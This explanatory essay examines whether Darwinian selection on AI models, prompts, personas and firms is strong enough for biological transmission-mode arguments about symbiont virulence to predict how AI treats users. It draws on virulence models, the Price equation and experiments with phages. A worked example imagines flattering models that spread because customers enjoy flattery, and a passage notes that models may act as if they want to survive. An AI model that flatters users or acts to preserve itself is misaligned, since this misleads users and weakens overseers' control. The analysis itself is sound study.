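# Whether Darwinian selection on AI systems is strong enough for transmission-mode arguments to apply

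## What transmission-mode arguments say about AI, and what they assume

A symbiont is an organism that lives in or on another organism, its host. Symbionts can help or harm their hosts, and biologists call harm to the host's survival or reproduction virulence. Much research on virulence concerns how symbionts reach new hosts. In vertical transmission, a host passes the symbiont to its offspring, as pea aphids do with the bacterium *Buchnera*. In horizontal transmission, the symbiont moves between hosts that are not parent and offspring, as the Ebola virus usually does.

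The route of transmission matters because it can tie the symbiont's descendants to the host's. A bacterium that travels only in its host's eggs leaves descendants only where the host leaves young. If it halves the number of young, it halves the number of its own carriers in the next generation. A virus that spreads between strangers, however, can end its host's chances of breeding and still multiply, as long as it reaches another host in time. Over many generations, strains of the egg-borne bacterium that spare or help their hosts should therefore outnumber the strains that do damage. *The Hematopoietic Organ*, a study of the insect bacterium *Wolbachia*, describes this as an alignment of the two partners' interests. "Interests" here means only that whatever adds to one partner's descendants adds to the other's.

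A transmission-mode argument uses the way a partner is transmitted to predict how helpful or harmful it will become. In biology this is a rule of thumb with known exceptions. *The evolution of transmission mode* describes a survey of 127 bacteria that live with hosts. Only 14 passed exclusively from parent to offspring. Of those, 11 were mutualists (symbionts that do more good than harm) and three were parasites. The sample is small, and the survey was weighted towards mutualists from the start. Shapiro and Turner (2014), in *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits*, point to helpful symbionts that spread horizontally, such as the luminous bacteria that bobtail squid take up from their surroundings. In their model, horizontal spread can itself favour usefulness when hosts prefer useful partners. Theorists disagree even about the basic case. According to *Virulence and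 Vertically Transmitted Pathogens*, vertical transmission lowers virulence in some models and raises it in others, depending on when immune defences burden hosts and what limits host numbers.

### The argument carried over to AI

Several writers have applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence. *Persona Parasitology* does so for AI personas that users pass to one another, a persona being a character that a language model takes on in conversation and that a text can call up again. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers AI systems that parents hand down to their children. The details differ, but an argument of this kind needs the same five premises:

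1. AI systems form a population of copies, some of which descend from others.
2. The copies differ in how they treat the people who use them.
3. Copies inherit those differences.
4. The differences affect how many further copies come into being.
5. The route of copying decides whether serving the user pays, that is, whether it leads to more copies.

If all five assumptions hold and an AI system gains new copies mainly because its current users do well, systems that serve those users should become common. Systems that exploit their users can also spread when copies pass between strangers.

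The prediction depends on all the premises. If a developer decides anew at each release how its model should behave towards users, the new model's behaviour reflects that decision and not how many copies the old model left. If customers choose among AI systems on price alone, kind and unkind systems multiply equally, whatever the mode of transmission.

The fifth premise is easy to accept too quickly. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because their existence depended on people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, tested this idea in a mathematical model of competing AI lineages. A lineage is a series of models, prompts or agents, each derived from an earlier one. In the model, helping people reduces a lineage's own replication. If the benefit goes to humanity at large, every lineage shares in it, including those that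 contributed nothing, so the helpful lineage replicates less than the others. Helpfulness spreads only when people direct support back to the systems that helped them, for example by restoring those systems first after a failure, so dependence on people is not enough. The model also assumes that lineages inherit a probability of behaving helpfully, so it cannot show that real AI systems pass on their behavior.

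### Lewontin's conditions

The premises about variation, inheritance and copying restate general conditions from evolutionary biology. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: members of a population vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to later generations. These are usually shortened to variation, differences in fitness (the expected number of descendants) and heredity. Darwinian selection is the change in a population that results when inherited differences cause some members to leave more descendants than others.

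Lewontin emphasised how little the recipe requires. Offspring can resemble their parents through genes or through culture. Resources don't have to be scarce either. Two strains of bacteria with surplus food undergo selection if one divides faster. The lack of genes in AI systems is therefore not an objection to applying the recipe to them.

*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) corrects the recipe in ways that bear on AI. Offspring must inherit the trait, but fitness need not be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, height evolves even if being tall brings no advantage a generation later. Heredity also requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than individuals drawn at random from different generations, which is a weak requirement.

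Godfrey-Smith also showed that counting offspring can be misleading. If one type splits in two after a day and another after two days, every individual has exactly two offspring, but the fast type doubles each day while the slow type multiplies by the square root of 2, about 1.41. After ten days, a single fast founder has 1,024 descendants and a slow one has 32. Speed matters in the same way for AI, since a user can copy a prompt in seconds while a developer needs far longer to train a successor model.

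### How a language model is made, copied and retired

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights and use gradient training, which adjusts them in small steps to reduce the model's error, at first in predicting the next piece of a text. Further training on worked examples and on rewards for good answers turns the model into an assistant and determines much of how it behaves towards users. The developer then freezes the weights and stores them as a file.

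A company usually releases a model either by keeping the file on its own servers and selling access to it, or by publishing the file for anyone to download. In both cases people copy the model by duplicating the file, and a popular service runs many identical copies at once. People also make new models from old ones. They fine-tune a model with a short extra course of gradient training, compress it to run on cheaper machines, merge it with another, or distil it, which means training a new model on an older one's output. Eventually the company withdraws the model in favour of a newer one, though a published file can survive on other people's disks.

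Withdrawing a model from service resembles what Godfrey-Smith calls culling. If members of one type die faster than the rest, the make-up of the population changes, but this is only part of evolution by natural selection until the survivors reproduce. When a developer withdraws its rudest model, the cull contributes to Darwinian selection if the remaining models then become the parents of later ones.

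AI models have family trees, and unequal reproduction is easy to find in them. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree as one original model at the root, with every other model fine-tuned from exactly one parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced such family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. One tree, which grew from an IBM language model, held 147 models in five generations. The original had 18 direct descendants, and only two of these had descendants of their own.

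### What might be reproducing

The word "copies" in the first premise is ambiguous, because quite different things could count as members of the population. These include weights, models, prompts (written instructions to a model), agents (models that software equips with tools and memory to carry out tasks), personas, and firms together with the AI systems they run.

| Candidate | How a new one arises | Where differences come from |
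|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone duplicates the file | Nowhere, unless someone alters the copy |
| Model family | Developers derive a new model from an old one | New data, methods and purposes |
| Prompt | Someone reuses the instructions | Edits by people or by models |
| Agent | A person or a program starts another one | Changes to its code, instructions or memory |
| Persona | A user brings the text that evokes it into a new conversation | Rewording, and differences among models and users |
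| Firm | Founders split off from a firm or imitate it, and take over its AI systems | Strategy, staff, and the tuning of the systems to the firm |

Weights on their own fail Lewontin's test because they are copied too faithfully to vary. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) points out that duplicating a weight file gives a perfect copy, so a model that replicated only in this way would never evolve. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) claims more broadly that heritable variation is not naturally present in modern AI systems, because many models are single, monolithic things that cannot generate it. This is fair for one file on one server, but much less convincing for the model families on Hugging Face, where people supply the variation.

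Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, sets out the conditions under which whole families of models would form a Darwinian population. New models must inherit substantial structure from their parents, and lineages must vary through inherited changes to that structure. Success in use must make a lineage more likely to serve as a parent, and that success must depend on the performance of the whole model. Dalla Riva treats these conditions as assumptions and works out their consequences. The paper uses benchmark performance as a stand-in for fitness, so even a population that met every condition might be selected for skill but not for how it treats users.

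Applying transmission-mode arguments to personas and firms first requires identifying what is being copied, which is difficult. *Persona Parasitology* argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of information and that the persona is more like a symptom, so a sincerely friendly persona could belong to a pattern that spreads at its users' expense. Rainey observes that one human society may expand and replace another, but that societies, unlike beehives, do not leave offspring that resemble them. The same doubt applies to a company that grows without founding another.

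### Whether selection acts, and whether it prevails

Lewontin's conditions are criteria for whether selection acts at all. Transmission-mode arguments also require selection to be strong enough, relative to everything else that changes AI systems, to determine how those systems end up treating people. Writers often conflate the two requirements.

Unequal reproduction does not settle whether selection is acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* notes that when variants reproduce at different rates, the variation may or may not have caused the difference. The cause may instead be chance, and biologists call the resulting change drift. The two fertile descendants of IBM's model may have been better than the other 16, or they may have been released at a favorable time. Hintze's experiments include a trait that selection could not act on. Small language models wrote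 out a "genome", a text that served as both the program for building an offspring and its training data. In one mutant, the word "ever" had turned into "evs." in a comment, which the computer ignores. All 20 of its offspring inherited the error. The trait varied and was heritable, but it had no effect on reproduction, so only drift could make it common or rare.

Where a trait does affect reproduction, the effect may still be too weak to matter. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, use a standard formula for the long-run probability *p* that a site in a host's genome carries the favourable of two variants:

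p = b·e^(2Nδ) / (1 + b·e^(2Nδ))

Here N is the size of the host population, δ is the advantage that the favourable variant gives, and b is the rate of mutation towards that variant divided by the rate away from it. If the advantage is one in a thousand and mutation is equally common in both directions (b = 1), p is 0.55 in a population of 100, 0.88 in a population of 1,000, and practically 1 in a population of 10,000. Lewontin's conditions hold in all three populations, which differ only in size.

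The term b matters even more for AI. If the population stays at 1,000 but mutations away from the favourable variant are a hundred times as common as mutations towards it, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.07, even though the strength of selection is unchanged. These numbers are only an illustration, because the formula assumes that mutations arise rarely and settle one at a time, and retraining a language model is nothing like that. But AI has a strong counterpart to lopsided mutation in directed change, meaning differences between parent and descendant that someone deliberately introduces. Godfrey-Smith allows that selection can act on directed variation, but adds that it may then have "less explanatory importance" than when variation is random.

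The Hugging Face data suggest that directed change is powerful among published models. Laufer and colleagues found that models from the same family resemble one another more than random pairs do, which is evidence of heredity. They also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Random, independent mutation would produce the reverse, because two siblings are separated by two steps of change, while a parent and child are separated by one. The siblings must therefore be changing in the same direction. The comparison uses the models' descriptive labels, such as licence, language and task, which contain no information about how a model treats its users.

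Theory also gives reason to expect other causes of change to outpace selection. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), compares three populations: one that adapts by selection alone, one whose members also learn and pass on what they learned, and one whose members generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. Selection alone is the slowest of the three when learning works well enough, because it can only spread good behaviour that some member already has. If that behaviour starts out rare, spreading it can take arbitrarily long.

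Much of the current dispute about AI evolution is about degree. In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may emerge soon, and the philosopher Maarten Boudry objected. According to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026), both sides regard uncontrolled evolution of AI as a serious threat, but Boudry thinks the three overstate how near it is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a reproducible way to tell when a particular deployment has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

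Selection may be stronger on some candidates than on others. A persona can pass through many conversations without any developer redesigning it, so selection has some room to act. The leading models come from a few companies that deliberately change each model's behavior before release, so directed change clearly has the advantage over selection in their case. Population size also matters. Lynch and colleagues find that even a symbiont with strictly vertical transmission evolves to exploit its host when the host population is below a critical size. The smallest host population they simulated had 1,000 members, far more than the number of companies that train frontier models.

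## How selection aligns a symbiont with its host

A small model can show which level of harm selection favours and how many generations it needs to get there. Suppose that many strains of a symbiont live in a population of hosts, one strain to a host. Each strain exploits its host at a fixed level x, from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the host leaves no young). A strain's fitness is the number of hosts it occupies in the next generation for each host it occupies now:

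W(x) = v·F(x) + h(x)

Here F(x) is the number of offspring an infected host leaves, v is the share of those offspring that inherit the symbiont, and h(x) is the number of unrelated hosts the symbiont infects. The first term is vertical transmission and the second is horizontal.

In a numerical example, an unharmed host leaves two offspring and exploitation reduces that number in proportion, so F(x) = 2(1 − x). New infections follow h(x) = b√x, where b measures how easily the symbiont reaches unrelated hosts. The square root gives diminishing returns, so raising x from 0 to 0.01 adds as many new infections as raising it from 0.01 to 0.04.

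A small increase in exploitation costs the strain inherited infections at a rate of 2v and gains it new ones at a rate of b/(2√x). Selection favours more exploitation while the gain is larger and less once the loss is larger. The two are equal at

x* = (b/4v)²

If b is greater than 4v, the formula gives a value above 1, and selection favours taking everything the host has.

| Share of offspring that inherit (v) | Ease of infecting strangers (b) | Favoured exploitation (x*) | Offspring per host |
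|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

The first three rows show the familiar prediction that harm rises as strangers become easier to infect. The last two show a less familiar result, that a symbiont that rarely infects strangers can still evolve to be harmful if most of its host's young don't inherit it. In those rows b stays at 0.4 and only inheritance gets worse, yet x* rises from 0.01 to 0.25.

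Poor inheritance can also eliminate a strain that does better than every rival strain. Suppose each host has two offspring, and a harmless symbiont passes only from parent to offspring, reaching 90% of them. An infected host then leaves an average of 1.8 infected offspring, while an uninfected host leaves two uninfected ones, so the infection becomes rarer every generation. To stop declining, the symbiont has to increase its host's number of offspring by about 11%. This is one reason symbionts that have lasted a long time through vertical transmission are often useful to their hosts and not merely harmless.

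### How long alignment takes

Selection moves a population toward x*, but the population may start far from it. Suppose that v = 1 and b = 0.4, and that 99% of infected hosts carry a harsh strain with x = 0.25 while 1% carry a mild strain with x = 0.01, the value selection favours. The harsh strain has fitness 2 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.70, and the mild strain has fitness 2 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 2.02. Each generation therefore multiplies the ratio of mild to harsh by 2.02/1.70, or about 1.19. For the mild strain to go from 1% to 99% of infected hosts, this ratio must grow 9,801-fold, which takes 54 generations.

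Selection removes gross exploitation fairly quickly, but mild exploitation takes far longer. A strain with x = 0.04 does four times the favoured amount of harm, but its fitness is 2.00, only 1% below the best. The strain with x = 0.01 would need 924 generations to rise from 1% to 99% of the population in competition with it.

Under Lewontin's conditions, all of this requires strains that differ and pass on their differences. If every host carries the strain with x = 0.25, the population stays at 0.25, even if a milder strain would be much fitter. Selection also can't make the population milder if strains differ but each new copy gets a random level of exploitation, because the mild strain's extra descendants are no milder than those of other strains.

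When mildness is inherited imperfectly, selection only partly aligns the symbiont with its host. If 5% of the mild strain's copies turn harsh each generation and no harsh copies turn mild, the mild strain levels off at 68% of infections instead of taking over. Above about 16%, the mild strain loses more copies this way than its higher fitness can replace, and it disappears even though its fitness is still 2.02 against the harsh strain's 1.70.

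The route of transmission predicts very little about how harmful a parasite will be until selection has had time to act. Ebert and Bull (2008) make this point about accidental infections, in which a parasite infects a host outside its usual cycle. The genes that cause the damage did not evolve in that host, so evolutionary principles cannot predict how severe the damage will be. The toxin that causes botulism, for example, did not evolve to kill people. Rabies and Ebola kill half or more of the people they infect, whereas cowpox, which milkmaids caught from cows, was so mild that Edward Jenner used it to protect people from smallpox.

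### The virulence trade-off

The model's results depend heavily on the shape of the curve h(x), which is an assumption based on the virulence trade-off. A parasite that multiplies faster produces more offspring to infect new hosts, but it also harms its host more, and if the host dies too soon, the parasite loses its remaining chances to spread. Selection should then favour an intermediate level of harm. If new infections instead rose in direct proportion to exploitation, so that h(x) = bx, selection would push x to an extreme: 0 when b is below 2v and 1 when b is above it.

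Ebert and Bull conclude that almost any level of virulence can evolve, depending on how it helps and harms the parasite. Biologists had earlier expected all parasites to become mild in time. Myxoma virus, which scientists released against Australia's rabbits in the 1950s, seemed to confirm this because it killed almost every rabbit at first and soon became less deadly. But the decline stopped after a few years (Science, 2003), and the virus still kills many of the rabbits it infects.

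Researchers dispute how much the trade-off explains outside the laboratory. Bull found support for it in experiments with viruses that infect bacteria. When he and his colleagues repeated the work under more realistic conditions, faster transmission still made the viruses more harmful, but only slightly. In 2003 he and Ebert argued that most of the evidence for the trade-off came from extreme or unnatural situations, and Ebert added that a way of making malaria less harmful would be useless if it took 10,000 years.

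Paul Ewald, who had proposed using the trade-off in public health, replied that the critics had ignored how diseases spread. Cholera can spread through dirty water even when its victims cannot leave their beds, but where the water is clean it depends on people well enough to handle food and shake hands. During the South American outbreak of the 1990s, Ewald found that the toxin output of cholera strains fell in Chile, which had clean water, while more harmful strains prevailed in Ecuador, where sanitation was poor. This fits the trade-off, though the two countries also differ in many other ways. Andrew Read, who thought Bull and Ebert were attacking an outdated version of the theory, conceded to Science that biologists did not know enough about any one disease to manage its virulence.

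### Several symbionts in one host

The model also gives each host a single strain. When several strains share a host, a strain that holds back bears the whole cost of its restraint, while its neighbours enjoy the healthier host too. Leeks, dos Santos and West (2019), in *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts*, separated this effect from the effect of the route itself. Their symbionts invest a share c of their resources in helping the host, and the favoured share is

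c* = R(f(1 − λ) + s) / (1 + R(f(1 − λ) + s − 1))

Here λ is the horizontal share of transmission, and f and s describe how fast the host's fecundity and survival rise with help. R is the relatedness of the symbionts in a host, which is 0 if they are no more alike than symbionts picked at random and 1 if they are identical. With f = s = 1 and R = 0.5, switching from fully horizontal to fully vertical transmission raises c* from 0.5 to 0.67. Raising R to 1 brings c* to 1 on either route. One reason c* can be high even with horizontal transmission is that horizontal spread in this model benefits from the host's survival, whereas in the W(x) model it grows only with harm.

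Under most of the conditions that Leeks and his co-authors examined, relatedness had more influence than the transmission route, which mattered mainly through its effect on relatedness. Vertical transmission keeps relatives together, while horizontal transmission mixes unrelated symbionts. Even under horizontal transmission alone, the favoured share of help is 0.1 if ten unrelated symbionts found each infection and 1 if a single symbiont does. Shapiro and Turner go further and find that more vertical transmission often weakens selection for benefits, though their model leaves out competition between symbionts inside a host.

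### Experiments that changed the route

Experimenters can test these ideas by forcing a symbiont to spread by one route and measuring how much it harms its host. In 1991 James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice tried this with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Many phages can either escape and invade another bacterium or pass to the daughter cells when their host divides. Bull's group created conditions that favoured the second route, and the viruses became much milder "within a few dozen generations" (Zimmer 2005, *From Enemies to Friends*). That is roughly in line with the 54 generations in the model, but the model's numbers were not chosen to fit phages, so the match may be a coincidence.

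In *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of Virulence*, Stewart, Logsdon and Kelley (2005) passed barley stripe mosaic virus from plant to plant for four generations, and its virulence nearly tripled while its infectivity nearly doubled. They then passed the same virus through seed for three generations. Its virulence fell by 40%, and its transmission through seed improved by 16%. If the 40% is measured from the peak, the virus was still more virulent than at the start, by a factor of up to 1.8. Virulence changed in the directions theory predicts, but the usual mechanism was missing, since the concentration of virus in a plant did not correlate with the harm to the plant.

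The barley virus also became worse at whichever route it was not using, so selection changed v and b, which the model treats as fixed. Bull's phages lost their capacity for horizontal transmission altogether. According to *The evolution of transmission mode*, a new route may need very little genetic change. For example, the parasite that causes dourine, a sexually transmitted disease of horses, is hard to tell apart from the parasite that causes sleeping sickness, which tsetse flies carry.

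Jellyfish and corals mostly pick up their algae from their surroundings, so theory predicts that the algae will exploit them, yet cheating by the algae is virtually unknown. To investigate, Joel Sachs and Thomas Wilcox (2006) imposed horizontal transmission (between unrelated hosts) and vertical transmission (from parent to offspring) on the algae of a jellyfish. An earlier account in Sachs's dissertation, *The evolution of cooperation and conflict, experimental model systems and theory*, reports that cheats evolved under horizontal transmission. They multiplied faster inside the jellyfish, dispersed more, and slowed their hosts' growth compared with vertically transmitted algae. The experiment supports the theory but makes the cooperation of wild algae harder to explain, because the algae were evidently capable of cheating. *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism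 continuum* (Herrera, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar change in bacteria that live inside amoebae, which became more infective and more virulent when they had to reach a new host to survive.

Some results fit only half of the prediction. In *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus*, Pagán, Montes and colleagues (2014) passed three strains of cucumber mosaic virus through the plant *Arabidopsis*. Passage through seed lowered virulence, but horizontal passage left it unchanged, according to the review *Vertical and horizontal transmission of plant viruses*. The plants also became more resistant under vertical transmission, so the virus's evolution accounts for only part of the reduction in harm.

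The clearest exception is in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* (Shapiro, Williams and Turner, 2016). The phage in this study turned out to speed up the growth of its host bacteria from the outset. The researchers grew it for 20 passages in 18 populations per treatment. They controlled horizontal transmission by varying the share of bacteria that were fresh and uninfected at the start of each passage (none, about 1%, about 50% or all). Infected bacteria from the treatments that allowed both vertical and horizontal transmission ended up growing fastest, even though more horizontal transmission should have eroded the phage's benefit to its host.

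When Shapiro and colleagues put the phages from those treatments into the original strain of bacteria, however, the benefit disappeared. The phage's harmfulness therefore depended partly on whether the host had evolved alongside it. Inheritance was also imperfect, because dividing cells sometimes lose the phage by chance. Of the 18 populations that received no fresh bacteria, 15 yielded no phage at the end, as the W(x) model predicts when v is below 1 and horizontal transmission is rare.

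### A comparison across species

Experiments like these cover a few species over short periods. Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, looked for the same pattern across 106 partnerships between bacteria and hosts including insects, plants, fungi and worms. They collected published experiments in which researchers had removed the bacteria, and recorded how far the host's fitness fell. Removing vertically transmitted symbionts cut host fitness by 52% on average, and removing horizontally transmitted ones cut it by 21%. The difference remained after they allowed for similarities between related species. It was largest for bacteria that supply nutrients, at 61% versus 19%.

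Some symbioses don't follow the average pattern. The giant tubeworm *Riftia* cannot live without its bacteria, even though it picks them up from the sea in each generation. Aphids reliably pass a protective bacterium to their offspring, but removing it causes no appreciable loss.

The study measured dependence, which is related to helpfulness but not the same. A host that has lost the ability to make a vitamin will suffer badly without the bacterium that makes it, even if the bacterium helps no more than it did a million years ago. The data are also correlational, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge. The study included only bacteria with a reported benefit, which excluded those that manipulate their hosts' reproduction. These are also vertically transmitted, and some do great harm.

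### *Wolbachia* and the sons of its hosts

*Wolbachia* lives inside the cells of an estimated 40 to 52% of arthropod species, and mothers pass it on in their eggs. In many species it kills the sons of infected mothers, although by the simplest transmission-mode argument it should be harmless or helpful.

This happens because sperm do not carry the bacterium. A son cannot pass *Wolbachia* on, so his death does not reduce its transmission, and increases it if his sisters do better without him. *The phage gene wmk is a candidate for male killing* (2019) lists three possible benefits to the sisters: less competition for food, less inbreeding, and eating their dead brothers' embryos. Newly hatched ladybirds get an important first meal this way, but for butterflies and moths the benefit is uncertain. *Uncovering the hidden players in Lepidoptera biology* (2018) points out that many of the species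 studied lay their eggs singly, so brothers and sisters seldom meet.

In the model, the mistake is that F(x) counts all the host's offspring, when only daughters transmit the symbiont. Suppose an infected mother normally raises one daughter and one son. A strain that kills the son, and thereby raises the average number of surviving daughters to 1.1, is 10% fitter than a harmless strain and will go from 1% to 99% of infections in 97 generations. The mother's total offspring fall from 2 to 1.1. In this case, perfect inheritance and strong selection together make the symbiont more harmful.

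The damage can be milder. In *Wolbachia Induces Male-Specific Mortality in the Mosquito Culex pipiens (LIN Strain)*, Rasgon (2012) followed infected mosquitoes through their lives and found that infection did not harm females but shortened males' lives by up to 30%. Selection had favoured limiting harm only in females, the sex that transmits the bacterium.

Male killing can also reduce a host population or drive it extinct, and extinction would destroy the bacterium too. Selection does not protect against this because it is "not a mechanism that can anticipate possible extinction", as George Williams put it in a remark that opens Ebert and Bull's chapter. The host may evolve resistance, however. The butterfly *Hypolimnas bolina* had far more females than males for over a century, until resistance to male killing spread through some of its populations. *Insect Sex Determination Manipulated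 by Their Endosymbionts* (2012) reports that the bacterium then stopped killing males but persisted through cytoplasmic incompatibility, in which infected males have few or no viable young with uninfected females. This puts uninfected females at a disadvantage and keeps the infection common.

The route of transmission is therefore a proxy for which parts of the host's success produce more copies of the symbiont, which for *Wolbachia* means producing daughters.

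### What the experimenters supplied

The experiments gave selection favourable conditions, including many generations of the virus. Over three or four generations of barley, the virus copied itself many times inside each plant, and every round of copying can produce new variants for selection to act on. Counting only the host's generations therefore makes alignment look faster than it was.

Copying was also faithful. Sachs and Bull later took two phages that normally compete and grew them under conditions where only bacteria infected with both survived. After 50 rounds, the two viruses often travelled in a single protein coat, and one had lost the ability to make its own. Zimmer reports that this took eight mutations in one virus and nine in the other. Everything else the viruses needed to function was copied intact through the 50 rounds, so improvements could accumulate.

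Finally, the experimenters tried to change only the transmission route, but they did not quite succeed, because changing the route tends to change other things too. *Narrow Bottlenecks Affect Pea Seedborne Mosaic Virus Populations during Vertical Seed Transmission* (2014) found that very few virus particles enter a seed. With so few founders, there is less competition inside the new plant, and this alone could lower virulence, even without selection for keeping the host fertile.

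The experimenters did not redesign the symbiont during the experiment. Sachs and Bull engineered their phages only once, before the first round, giving each a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic. After that, the viruses changed through copying errors, and the conditions in the beaker determined which errors spread.

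## How gradient training differs from selection

Developers constantly edit language models, which nobody did to the viruses between rounds of those experiments. A new generation of models can therefore be more flattering than the last because flattering models left more descendants, or because the descendants differ from the models they came from. An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s separates the two effects.

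### The Price equation

The equation gives the change in the average of a trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a parent's score for the trait, z̄ is the average score, and Δz̄ is the change in that average. w is the number of descendants a parent leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, the average of w times z minus w̄ times z̄. It is positive when high-scoring parents tend to leave more descendants. Δz is a descendant's score minus its parent's. E is an average over all parents, and the factor w makes a parent with four descendants count four times as much as a parent with one.

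The first term is selection. The second is change between parent and descendant, and in AI it includes all directed change.

Suppose a company has four models that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for flattery on a scale from 0 to 1. They leave 1, 1, 2 and 4 copies, perhaps because customers enjoy flattery. The average score is 0.5 and the average number of copies is 2. The average of score times copies is (0.2 + 0.4 + 1.2 + 3.2)/4 = 1.25, so the covariance is 1.25 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing this by the average number of copies gives 0.125, the amount that selection adds to average flattery.

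If the company leaves the copies as they are, Δz is 0 and the average rises to 0.625. If it retrains them so that each copy scores half as much as its parent, the second term is −0.3125 and average flattery falls. A weaker correction has a different result:

| Cut in each copy's flattery | Selection | Directed change | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.125 | 0 | 0.625 |
| A tenth | +0.125 | −0.0625 | 0.5625 |
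| A fifth | +0.125 | −0.125 | 0.5 |
| A half | +0.125 | −0.3125 | 0.3125 |

Selection is equally strong in all four rows. Retraining outweighs it once the company cuts flattery by more than a fifth.

The selection term also equals a slope times a variance. The slope measures how steeply relative fitness (w divided by w̄) rises with the trait, and the variance measures how much the parents differ in the trait. In the example these are 2.5 and 0.05. If the four models were half as far apart, with the same slope, selection would add a quarter as much, about 0.03. Retraining works even when the models don't differ, since a company can halve the flattery of four identical models.

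The Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any population and predicts nothing by itself. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's joke that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, answers that the equation is useful as a general definition of selection. A covariance counts as selection only if one of the two quantities is a true fitness, meaning the growth factor that turns a parent's share of the old population into its descendants' share of the new one. Anyone who calls a process selection therefore has to specify the members, their population, and what makes some of them more numerous.

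Gardner keeps drift out of the first term by replacing each parent's actual number of descendants with the average number across all possible outcomes.

### One step of gradient training

If developers want a model's single weight, x, to be 3, they can define the error as (x − 3)². At x = 1 the error is 4 and its slope is −4, so the error falls as x rises. Each step of gradient training subtracts a small fraction of the slope, set by the learning rate, from x. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes x from 1 to 1.4. The slope there is −3.2, so the next step takes x to 1.72, and each further step brings it closer to 3.

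Training a language model adjusts billions of weights at once. The software runs the model on a batch of examples and compares its output with the desired output. It then calculates how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

This procedure lacks most of what selection requires. It trains one model, so there is no population whose make-up could change. The new weights overwrite the old ones, so nothing reproduces or dies. Developers save copies of the weights during training, but these don't compete unless someone later chooses among them. The developers set the target of 3, and the training step would be the same whether the model ran on a million servers or had never been used.

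If the members of the population are whole models, the change made by gradient training falls entirely in the second term of the Price equation. With only one member, the covariance in the first term is zero, so all of the change is the difference between the model before and after the update. A system that developers keep updating this way continues to exist without having offspring, which Rainey calls "persistence without descent".

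The essay *The Resource Frame* (Drexler, 2026) adds a difference in how the two processes use failure. A bad intermediate state in gradient training provides information, because its error shows which way to go, whereas an organism that dies young contributes only its absence to later generations. In the example, x = 1 was a poor value, but the slope there led to a better one.

Eric Drexler, the essay's author, also argues more broadly that selection in machine learning acts on parameters (the weights), architectures (the network designs) and training procedures, rather than on "whole systems facing survival pressures". The test in each case is how well the result performs the tasks people care about. A system's own persistence is not part of the training objective, so training gives it no basic drive to survive.

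Drexler uses the word "selection" loosely here. The weights in a single training run have no fitness in Gardner's sense, since no weight leaves more descendants than another. The claim fits architectures and procedures better, because researchers try many and reuse the ones that work, and competition among companies affects which ones spread. But Drexler's conclusion about persistence does not depend on the wording, because a training objective that rewards correct answers does not measure how many copies the model leaves.

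Models may still behave as if they wanted to survive. As Drexler points out, they learn from text by people who value their own lives and seek power, and they can reproduce those patterns in contexts that prompt them. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for the results of its actions, can produce similar behaviour. Both matter for safety, but transmission-mode arguments rely on a different mechanism, in which a partner behaves as it does because of how many copies that behaviour produced in the past.

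### Training as development

A training run may be a stage within evolution even if it is not itself evolution. Dalla Riva compares training to an organism's development and treats the finished model as the organism. In this scheme, models reproduce when people fine-tune them, distil them or train successors from them. Mutations are changes to the architecture, data mix or post-training. The spread of methods between laboratories corresponds to horizontal transfer.

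On this view, training and selection apply different standards to a model. Training usually rewards accurate prediction of the next piece of text. Afterwards, customers and developers decide which models to keep and build on, partly from benchmark results. A distinction that hardly helps with prediction, such as whether computer code is correct, can matter a great deal at this second stage.

Dalla Riva tested the idea on very small language models trained on programs in Lisp, a language full of paired brackets. Each model's training recipe had one adjustable number, α, the share of the code that kept its brackets. The rest had them removed. The models learned only to predict text, without labels showing which programs had balanced brackets. Dalla Riva then measured how much better they predicted balanced code than code with its brackets shuffled. The difference was −0.002 at α = 0, 0.46 at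 α = 0.1 and 0.78 at α = 1.

In a second stage, Dalla Riva let a population of recipes evolve, with better-scoring models more likely to become parents. Average α rose from 0.47 to 0.89 in 25 generations. The population had variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, and selection worked. Descendants inherited the recipe. The models learned about brackets entirely through gradient training, and selection changed only the text that later models learned from.

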